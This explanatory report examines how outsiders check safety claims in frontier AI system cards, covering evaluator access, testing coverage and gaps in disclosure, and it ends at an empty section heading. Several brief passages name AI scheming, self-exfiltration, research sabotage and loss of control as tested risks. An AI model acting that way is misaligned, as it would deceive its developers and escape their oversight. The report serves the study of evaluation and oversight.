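# Outside scrutiny of the safety claims in frontier AI system cards and technical reports

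## What a system card claims and who checks it before publication

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build them and usually publish a long document about a new model's safety when they release it. The document reports tests of whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, whether it behaves as its developer intends, and whether its protections against misuse work. The company writes the document, runs most of the tests and chooses the publication date. No journal editor or referee has to approve it. Outsiders also take part, some before release, but how much they can establish depends on what the company lets them see.

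### The documents

Developers call the document that comes out with a model a system card, a model card or a model report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September 2026 and runs to more than 200 pages. (Fable and Mythos are one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has the stricter safeguards; Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to vetted users.)

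A safety framework is a policy, written before any single system card, in which a company sets out which model abilities call for which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is its Preparedness Framework. Companies sometimes declare that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on release day, that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that the company had strengthened its protections accordingly.

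A risk report is broader than a system card. Anthropic publishes risk reports on a separate schedule, and each one covers all of the company's models and argues from the evidence to an overall level of risk. One chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) deals with models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, and its argument has eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses the card for a new model to discuss how that model changes the latest report's assessment, so readers need both documents to follow the whole argument.

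A system card and its accompanying reports do not always come out together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 was public by 6 February, when the company logged its first corrections, but the accompanying report on sabotage risk followed on 10 February. Cards also change after release. OpenAI (2026) revised the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September, nearly three weeks after launch, to add the model's results on updated alignment tests. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and two days later corrected a misstated test setting and several figures labelled with the wrong model name. These changes are small, but they mean that a critic may have quoted a version of the card that is no longer online.

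### Kinds of safety claim

Most of the numbers in a system card are not safety claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a position paper about standards for a leading machine-learning conference, distinguishes safety claims from descriptions by how a number is used. A model's score of 58% on a virology test is a description. It becomes part of a safety claim when someone uses it to argue that the model falls below a threshold, has adequate protections or is fit for release. The paper lists six overlapping categories of safety claim, which can be combined into four with little loss.

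STREAM, a 28-item checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, is a good starting point for identifying the evidence each claim needs. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Claim | Example from Anthropic | Evidence an outsider would need | Usual gap |
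|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability is absent | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests hard enough to reveal the ability, the exact model version, and the elicitation (the effort put into getting the model to show its full ability) | Reed and colleagues found no full account of elicitation in any of the three reports |
| A threshold is not crossed | Mythos 5.1 cannot replace rare weapons expertise | The threshold, the results, and a rule fixed beforehand for getting from one to the other | Reed and colleagues found no stated conditions that would prove a conclusion wrong |
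| A safeguard works | Anthropic found no critical-severity way around Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards | The attacks tried, the skill and time of the attackers, the scoring rules | Vishwarupe and colleagues report that developers withhold the attack prompts and scoring rules |
| The remaining risk is low | Catastrophic harm from misaligned models is a low risk | All of the above, plus the list of ways things could go wrong and the reasons for thinking it complete | Vishwarupe and colleagues describe vague methods and testers drawn only from inside the company |

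A claim that a model lacks a capability is fragile because outsiders cannot tell a weak model from a weak test. OpenAI's report on o3, a model from April 2025, gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format had probably hidden o3's advantage in virology.

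The claims also depend on one another. A company that concedes a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra, has to rely on its safeguards to argue that the model is safe, and a claim about remaining risk depends on all the other claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the evidence gets thinner as claims move from capabilities towards overall risk. Developers of ordinary capability benchmarks often release the questions. Safety test results tend to be published as a summary statistic, and the findings of red teams (people who try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model) as prose without a protocol. They rate the reproducibility of a card's overall risk conclusion as "near zero". The ranking is their own judgement, informed by two transparency indexes, and the bottom grade looks too harsh for the Mythos 5.1 card, in which Anthropic devotes some sixteen pages to chemical and biological tests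 alone.

### One claim, from test to release

The main conclusion of those sixteen pages is that Mythos 5.1 does not cross a threshold called CB-2. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists whom it would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. (A lower threshold, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons for people with basic training. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached that one.)

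Anthropic publishes its definition of CB-2 and reworded it in version 3.3 of its policy. A model used to meet the definition if it could significantly help people seeking such weapons, but now it must be able to substitute for scarce expertise. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, one of his many newsletter posts on system cards, Zvi Mowshowitz called the change a weakening because the new threshold is strictly harder to meet and other kinds of help no longer count.

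Anthropic ran two automated tests relevant to CB-2 with the company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model receives a set of RNA sequences with a score for each, but isn't told what the scores measure. It must predict the scores of further sequences and design new ones that score high. Since 2018 Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in the field. Anthropic set two thresholds in advance: a mean score above the 75th percentile of those people, and a mean score above the best of them. Mythos 5.1 passed the first threshold on both prediction and design, and one of its eight runs beat the best human at prediction. In the other test, the model predicts whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble properly, and Mythos 5.1 passed the threshold there too.

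A model can score high on these tests and still correctly receive a verdict of "not crossed". Anthropic regards the tests as necessary but insufficient signs of the underlying ability, so a model that fails them very likely lacks the ability, but passing doesn't establish that a model has it. Once a model passes, the automated tests no longer support a verdict of "not crossed", which then depends entirely on human judgement.

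The human evidence is mixed. Experts rated the model's help with weapons scenarios from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insight on a par with a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic also held a 16-hour exercise with the firm Frontier Design Group, in which five teams, all using the model, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with a plant-disease specialist did marginally better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best team of generalists outscored a specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists with the model largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario, and Anthropic agreed. Because the threshold is about replacing experts,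 this result counts against the verdict. It does not refute it, since the specialist teams still had a small advantage and Anthropic describes the specialists as PhD-level biologists, not as world leaders.

Anthropic bases the verdict on four weaknesses: few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, occasional misreporting of published findings, and badly calibrated estimates. The red teamers who documented them mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are somewhat worse in that version than in the final one. It observed similar failings in the final model and writes that the difference between the versions modestly reduces its confidence. However, it states in its summary a few pages earlier that all the evaluations were run on the final version, which is inconsistent with this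 account.

At release, Anthropic hedged against being wrong about CB-2 by applying the same biological safeguards it had used for the previous Mythos and Fable models. These safeguards are broader than the ones on its weaker models.

| Step | What Anthropic published | What an outsider cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The full definition | Which result would have counted as crossing it |
| Test | Design, time limits, scoring method | The sequences, the weapons scenarios, the helpful-only model |
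| Score | Charts, medians, human comparisons | The model's answers and the experts' full reports |
| Verdict | The four weaknesses, with short descriptions | How Anthropic weighed them against the high scores, and whether anyone inside disagreed |
| Release | The choice of safeguards | The internal discussion, and how much the verdict counted in it |

The gap in the first row remained in November, when Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. In a similar exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold and asked how much higher the estimate would have had to be to cross it.

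Several outside organisations supplied parts of the evidence for the CB-2 claim before publication. Dyno graded the RNA answers, external experts rated scenarios, and independent specialists graded the crop-disease plans. In the biology pages, Anthropic mentions no outside body that reviewed the verdict itself.

Anthropic did bring in an evaluator on a different question, whether Mythos 5.1 could dramatically speed up AI research. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests frontier models, received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a member of staff and ten business days of access to the model. METR worked unpaid and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final wording. In the card, Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment. Consistency is weaker than verification, and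 METR has been careful to distinguish the two. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, on the same terms, METR (2026) wrote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

### Checking, replicating, reviewing, contradicting

Outsiders can examine a safety claim through replication, review or checking, which people often confuse. Replication means repeating a reported test to see whether the result recurs. If a university laboratory obtained the RNA task and got the same scores, it would have replicated a score but learned nothing more about whether the model can stand in for a weapons expert. Review means reading the developer's evidence and judging whether the conclusion follows from it, which may involve no testing. Checking means comparing the claim with one's own evidence, usually from a different test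 of the same ability.

Any of these checks can contradict a claim, but only if the outsider's evidence and the claim cannot both be right. A critic who points out that a card lacks elicitation details has found a gap, but the claim may still be true. Similarly, an evaluator who finds nothing wrong in ten days has confirmed little unless the tests would have exposed a problem had there been one.

### Five levels of access

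What outsiders can check depends first on their access. Anyone can use the published text to review the stated argument, compare one card with another and catch errors like the one about model versions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. They note that such information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and a reader cannot tell from it whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

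At the next level, outsiders can run their own tests on the released model and replicate any test whose materials are public. However, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards can hide the upper limit of a model's ability, and that usage caps may prevent enough runs for a reliable statistic. Anything outsiders find at this stage also comes too late to affect the release decision.

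Some evaluators get the model before the public does. Charnock and colleagues sort this third level by depth of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the output, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access includes all the internals and lets the evaluator retrain the model. The length of access matters as much as its depth. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the longest periods in Charnock and colleagues' scheme exceed twenty business days.

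The fourth level consists of non-public documents: internal test results, details of training, and unredacted risk reports. Outside reviewers cannot check some claims without them. When Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not dramatically accelerating AI research, it relied partly on internal measures of its pace of progress, many of which it had redacted from the public version of the August risk report. Reviewers could not recover those figures by testing the model, however long they spent on it.

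At the fifth level, an evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's, and can look for evidence that the company withheld or did not think to provide. Even this access has limits. Brundage and colleagues propose formal audits at four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They equate the lowest level with the best current practice and judge the top two not yet feasible.

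An evaluator can have different kinds of access to the same company at different times, and a system card may include findings from only the earlier access. METR's (2026) observations in the Mythos 5.2 card date from 23 September and draw on access to the model and some information from Anthropic. By the time the card came out on 9 November, METR had published a separate assessment based on far more internal material, and it referred readers to that assessment for its broader view.

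## How often outsiders test frontier models, and how much the reports say about it

In spring 2026, four of nine leading AI companies named outside organisations that had tested their best public model before release. None of the nine mentioned an independent check of its own safety evaluations for that model. These counts come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts grades companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that publishes the index, gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. It could not verify the companies' accounts and assumed their official reports were truthful. The counts cover only what companies disclosed, so they may miss some outside testing.

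### Four companies out of nine

The four companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 names no outside tester. The institute found no public mention of outside pre-release tests of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or the French company Mistral. Only Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, confirmed in the survey that it had commissioned none. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral may have invited testers without disclosing it, though a company has little reason to hide a test that went well.

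The number of outside testers varies a lot. OpenAI named seven for GPT-5.5, including two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Meta named eight for Muse Spark. Anthropic named only the UK institute for Claude Opus 4.7. One panel member complained of Anthropic's "minimal external footprint", but Anthropic still got the highest overall score in the index, a C+.

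These lists aren't quite comparable. Meta counted four organisations whose work included threat modelling, experimental design and interpreting results. Anthropic also uses outside partners in this way (Dyno Therapeutics worked on the biology tests for Opus 4.7, and later for Mythos 5.1), but it did not count them as external testers. If it had counted as Meta did, Anthropic would have named more than one external tester.

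OpenAI and Google also each reported in the survey that the longest continuous access for any tester was between two and three weeks, while Anthropic and Meta gave no figure. OpenAI and Meta provided a helpful-only model, and Google provided one without the filters relevant to the tester's field. All three capped the number of queries. None of them selected the survey's two options for deeper access, unrestricted retraining of the model and direct access to its internals, so the outside testers worked mostly with black-box access.

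"Before release" means before the public gets the model, and a company's own staff may have been using it for some time. OpenAI answered that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use had begun. Meta's testers finished before broad internal use began, and Anthropic and Google did not specify the timing. The order matters most for a model like GPT-5.5, which OpenAI classed as having "High" cybersecurity ability. In the same survey, OpenAI acknowledged that internal use of such models is itself a risk, because hacking skill could help a model copy itself out of the company or sabotage research.

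The index also has an indicator for whether a company commissions outside experts to verify the accuracy and conduct of its own dangerous-capability evaluations and to judge how it interpreted the results. The entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned". These entries cover nine particular models and don't mean that such reviews never happen. METR, for example, lists reviews of developers' risk assessments among its work. The entries may also change soon, because a White House body called SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

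### The risks that outsiders test

The following table uses the Future of Life Institute's evidence on the four companies that named testers. Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis but did not say which of them tested for which risk, so its column shows only the areas covered. Scheming means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, and a jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards.

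| Risk area | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | UK AI Security Institute | Irregular, CAISI, UK AI Security Institute | Covered | Irregular |
| Scheming and loss of control | UK AI Security Institute | Apollo Research | Covered | Apollo Research |
| Biology and chemistry | None named | SecureBio, CAISI, UK AI Security Institute | Covered | SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design |
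| Resistance to jailbreaks | None named | UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | None named | Scale AI, HandshakeAI |
| Manipulation of people | None named | None named | Covered | None named |
| Ability to do AI research | None named | None named | Only sabotage of research, on Gemini 3 Pro | None named |

Outsiders tested all four models on cybersecurity and loss of control, and three on biology and chemistry. Specialist organisations exist in these fields, which probably explains much of the pattern. The same few organisations recur, with Apollo Research working for three of the four companies and Irregular and SecureBio for two each.

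Models' ability to do AI research got the least outside attention. The worry is that a model could speed up or take over the development of its successors, possibly faster than anyone can check them. All four companies tested for this ability themselves, but none named an outsider who measured it. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR decided against a direct evaluation because it was short of capacity and had prioritized a longer pilot project with OpenAI.

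Few other organisations do this work, so one organisation's staffing can leave such a gap. METR's public list has 15 reports on models' ability to act autonomously, from March 2023 to September 2026. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the developer, always OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three without company involvement, on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. None of the 15 covers a model from Google, Meta, xAI or Mistral.

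Manipulation is almost as neglected. Google's testers looked at radicalisation, extremism and harms to democracy for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google listed manipulation among the areas that outsiders covered for 3.1 Pro. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 in two simulated influence campaigns but named no outside tester. The institute found no manipulation tests, internal or external, for GPT-5.5 or Muse Spark. One panel member said the companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and noted that they don't explain how they choose the risks. An invited tester can do little about that choice if the company also decides what the tester examines.

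The institute also found no human uplift trial for any of the nine models. In these trials, researchers compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help, which gives the most direct evidence on whether the model makes an attacker more capable. Anthropic had run two for the previous Opus model. Panoplia Laboratories, an outside laboratory, had run a randomised trial of models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which novices did real laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded that trial. Such trials are slow, and companies now release models every few weeks, so outside trials will usually cover a model that a newer one has replaced.

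### Releases since June 2026

METR has partly filled the gap on AI research, at least for Anthropic. Before it tested Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, it had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's June card. Anthropic also reported that the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Each of these models may have had more testers than the table lists.

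| Model and public release | Card | Outside testers (at least) | Risk area | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Yes | METR | AI research | Yes |
| GPT-5.6, July | Not checked | METR | Autonomous abilities | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5, summer | Yes | UK AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | Yes | METR | AI research | Yes |
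| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Yes | METR | AI research | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November | Yes | METR | AI research | Yes, an early version |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max, Ergo, Mistral Large 4 (all autumn) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The November entry shows a trade-off in the timing of outside tests. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 predate the release by 47 days, which is long enough for a developer to act on bad results. However, METR tested a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early", and its results apply to the released model only if later training changed little. An evaluator who waits for the final version avoids this problem but may have only days to work.

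*New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. METR's report is dated 26 June, and OpenAI opened the model to everyone on 9 July. The public release waited for the government's assessment, a delay that an invited evaluator has no power to impose.

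### Two pages out of 122

Readers learn about most outside tests from the developer's system card, which usually says little about them. For the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute looked for evaluations of dangerous capabilities in the documents for seven flagship models and counted the pages on evaluations by outsiders.

| Model | Length of card or technical report, in pages | Pages on outside evaluations |
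|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus (Anthropic) | 122 | 2 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 31.5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 17 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 14.5 | None listed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22 | None listed |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu AI, now Z.ai) | 12.5 | None listed |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | No card found | None listed |

Outside evaluations made up under 2% of Anthropic's card and about 16% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's card was almost four times as long, so the percentages overstate the difference, but OpenAI still devoted more than twice as many pages to them. Anthropic's card also had a 29-page assessment of the model's alignment, most of it the company's own work. Page counts are a crude measure, because a developer can report a month of testing in a paragraph. A year later, the institute cited six pages of the Opus 4.7 card in its entry on outside tests.

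Some of the seven models came out with little or no safety documentation. xAI announced Grok 3 without reporting any safety evaluations, and the 22-page document on DeepSeek-R1 contained none either. Google published a short card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called a "preview". It promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available, so people could use the model before the fuller report existed.

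### What the reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined what evaluation reports tell readers about the evaluators. It covered 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, 13 by developers and seven by outside bodies such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute. Each report received a score from 0 to 2 on nine items, including the evaluators' identity, their access, and the integrity of the process. The scores measure only how thoroughly a report covers an item, so a report could get full marks for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed the evaluators' work.

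The reports were fairly informative about what the evaluators had tested (an average of 1.25) and how (1.15), but much less so about the circumstances of the testing. Twelve of the 20 reports described the evaluators' expertise, but 17 omitted their background, such as their track record. Seventeen also omitted how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest and their contracts. The other three mostly covered the people hired to provide human comparison scores. Thirteen reports didn't specify the evaluators' access to the model or their time and computing resources. None stated what would make its results out of date, such as further training of the model.

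As a rough comparison, the seven outside reports averaged about 1.0 across all nine items and the 13 developers' reports about 0.8, a small difference for so few documents. Developers did better on the integrity of the process, where two reports from Google and one from Cohere were the only ones to score above zero, and all seven outside reports scored zero. An outside evaluation is worth more than an internal one mainly because the evaluator is independent, but these seven reports gave readers no information for judging that independence.

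The gaps in the reports are unlikely to be due to bad faith. One of the ten experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that evaluators lacked time, or thought that technical detail was enough to show the quality of their work. Most of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that the researchers examined did not ask for this information either. Eight called for reports to cover the integrity of the process, and two called for them to cover the evaluators' access and resources.

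Disclosure of outside testers' independence has improved in places since early 2025. METR now opens its summaries with a note on independence, which covers payment and the developer's right to edit the text. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that, among the testers of its models, CAISI, the UK institute and METR had no financial ties to the company. This implies that Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular did. The Future of Life Institute found no statement about the financial independence of Anthropic's or Meta's testers.

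Transparency in general, by contrast, has declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover much more than safety testing. The average score fell from 58 points the year before to 40, partly because the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. Seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, but the research team prepared Anthropic's, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

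Published counts probably understate how much testing takes place. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators, including the US and UK government bodies in some of their work, prefer to keep their full findings private. OpenAI also has the final say on which excerpts go into its cards, and Google publishes only its own high-level summary of what outsiders found. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider shift toward developers sharing information privately, which both voluntary commitments and recent laws encourage. Private disclosure may still lead a company to fix a problem, but other researchers cannot check the result.

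## What readers find in the published text

Anyone can check a system card by reading it, without access to the model or permission from the company, and can start on the day of release.

### High scores without an argument

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by June 2025. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website about the companies' safety work. The argument has four premises:

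1. Companies call their models safe because of the results of dangerous-capability tests.
2. Many of those results are strong, especially in biology and hacking.
3. The companies mostly don't explain why such results are compatible with safety, or which results would change their minds.
4. Elicitation is often weak, so the models can do more than the scores suggest, and readers can't work out how much more.

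If these findings are right, the reports don't support their safety claims. A missing explanation matters most when scores are high, as in OpenAI's biology tests of o3, and weak elicitation matters most when they are low, as in Anthropic's software tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) covers four biology tests.

| Test | Human comparison | Result for o3 |
|---|---|---|
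| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | None mentioned | Helpful-only version above 20% in every category; OpenAI considers the test nearly saturated |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Average 40% | 59% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 19 PhD scientists: median 42%, consensus 54% | Only the helpful-only version with web browsing beat the median; no version beat the consensus |
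| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | PhD experts: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two |

Stein-Perlman overstated the results in writing that OpenAI's model matched or substantially outperformed the experts on every test but the first. This is true of the virology test, but nearly every version of o3 did worse than the median scientist on the protocol test. On the tacit knowledge test, the result depends on which expert baseline is used, and OpenAI never specifies which one matters for its threshold. Readers will conclude that o3 is better than most experts if they use the 80th percentile, but that it isn't good enough if they use the consensus.

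OpenAI decided that o3 did not reach its "High" threshold in biology, which concerns help for novices. It also wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices", repeating a judgement from the card for an earlier product. It said that help for experts adds little risk because they already know a lot, but it gave no such reason for novices, so Stein-Perlman's main point is still right, despite the overstatement.

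The hacking section has the same gap. With 12 attempts per task, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges, and OpenAI called this insufficient without publishing what score would have been enough. OpenAI's second argument is better because readers can judge the reason for its conclusion. It put o3 into two simulated networks, and the model couldn't complete an attack on either unless OpenAI supplied part of the solution.

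### One attempt or ten

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from early 2025, describes how the company tried to rule out that the model could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic considered this ruled out if the model failed at a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. One test used 42 real software problems, each estimated to take more than an hour. Anthropic set the threshold at an average pass rate above 50%, and the model reached 23%.

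This apparently comfortable margin depends on counting single attempts. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic had earlier planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds a tenth of the time is probably easy to improve. Under that rule, a model that averages 23% on single attempts could get very different scores. If it always solves the same 23% of the tasks and no others, its score stays at 23%. If each try at each task has an independent 23% chance of success, it will pass about 93% of the tasks (1 − 0.77¹⁰ ≈ 0.93). The true figure lies somewhere in between, and a reader would need the results for each task to find it. This doesn't prove that the model should have failed the safety test, because Anthropic might also have set a higher threshold for ten tries.

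Readers can compare Anthropic's results with METR's on RE-Bench, METR's collection of research engineering tasks. A score of 0 matches the solution the model starts with, and 1 matches an expert's solution. On four of the tasks, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for its predecessor. METR had previously measured 0.51 for the predecessor on the same tasks. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic found between the two models.

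Anthropic wrote that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in infrastructure, which it hoped to reduce in a future release. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse but concedes that there may be a good reason. Even METR's figure is far below the expert's score, so Anthropic's conclusion may have been right. But Anthropic's and METR's scores differ so much that readers can't treat 0.24 as a measure of what the model could do. The contents list of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) has no entry for RE-Bench among the AI research tests, so readers can no longer make this comparison.

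The number of attempts also made a large difference at Google DeepMind. The score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, and elicitation was better in some other tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that OpenAI used the consensus of 32 answers on multiple-choice biology questions. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested helpful-only models. OpenAI acknowledges in the o3 card that its results are a lower bound on the model's ability, but a lower bound is weak evidence that an ability is absent.

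Anthropic had already written in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card that it considers some biology thresholds and results too sensitive to publish, and that it shares the complete assessment with its outside testers. This can justify leaving out a number, but it doesn't justify the thresholds that Anthropic did publish. Stein-Perlman calls one of these "absurd". It was set for a test of 33 questions about biological weapons, and the model would have reached it by equalling or beating experts on more than 80% of the questions. The model beat the experts on 17 questions, which Anthropic counted as below the threshold.

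A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post defended such high thresholds by arguing that current tests are poor indicators of real ability because they don't require long-term memory or continuous learning. If the commenter is right, a high score is little evidence of danger, but then the company must base its verdict on something other than the tests and needs to explain what. In the same discussion, Stein-Perlman doubted that test results influence companies' safeguards or release decisions much.

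### Scoring the reports against a checklist

Reviewers using STREAM, the checklist behind some of the gaps described earlier, apply the same questions to every report. This matters because a critic who chooses the examples can make any report look bad. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed the checklist in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers only benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks.

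The 28 items fall into six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how the test works and who grades it, elicitation, the model's results, human or other comparison scores, and interpretation. Some items apply only to tests with human graders and others only to tests with automatic ones, so no more than 23 apply to any one test. Each item has a minimum that earns partial credit and further elements that earn full credit. A company that withholds a detail because it is dangerous to publish can still get credit by showing the detail to an independent third party who vouches for it in the report.

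STREAM measures the quality of the reporting. A company could run a useless test, describe it perfectly and get full marks.

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them independently scored every item and gave written reasons, and then all three met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. Only one person made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three had also helped to write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of it. They sent their judgements to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the scores.

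| | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items at least partly met | 11 of 20 for the protocol test, 8 of 22 for the long-form questions | At most 11 of 23 for any test | At most 5 of 19 for any test |
| Human scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| An example question with an answer | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
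| Concrete results that would overturn the conclusion | No | No | No |

Across all the tests, eight of the 23 items were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying one another, often by adding a number that is already public. For instance, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues took human scores from published studies of the benchmarks and found that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the humans, who answered a harder version of the test.

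This shows what a reader can achieve without any access. DeepMind said it reached its verdict because the model did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" towards a weapon. With the human scores added, the published results give that verdict little support, so a reader has to rely on DeepMind's hands-on testing, and the company shared no details of that testing.

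Companies may find it harder to supply the missing conditions for overturning a conclusion. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI already uses "indicative thresholds" internally, and that Anthropic publishes a threshold for each test but doesn't explain how it combines the tests into a verdict. They accept that a company may prefer an overall judgement to a fixed rule. They suggest that it publish in advance a set of results that would signal higher risk, without committing to treat them as decisive.

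Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues picked them because they were among the most detailed available. The checklist also covers very different shares of the companies' biology testing. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For the other kinds of evaluation, Epoch AI found too little information to work out what the results meant. Anthropic's score therefore leaves out more than half of its biology testing, including the parts hardest for a reader to interpret.

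### The faults in later cards

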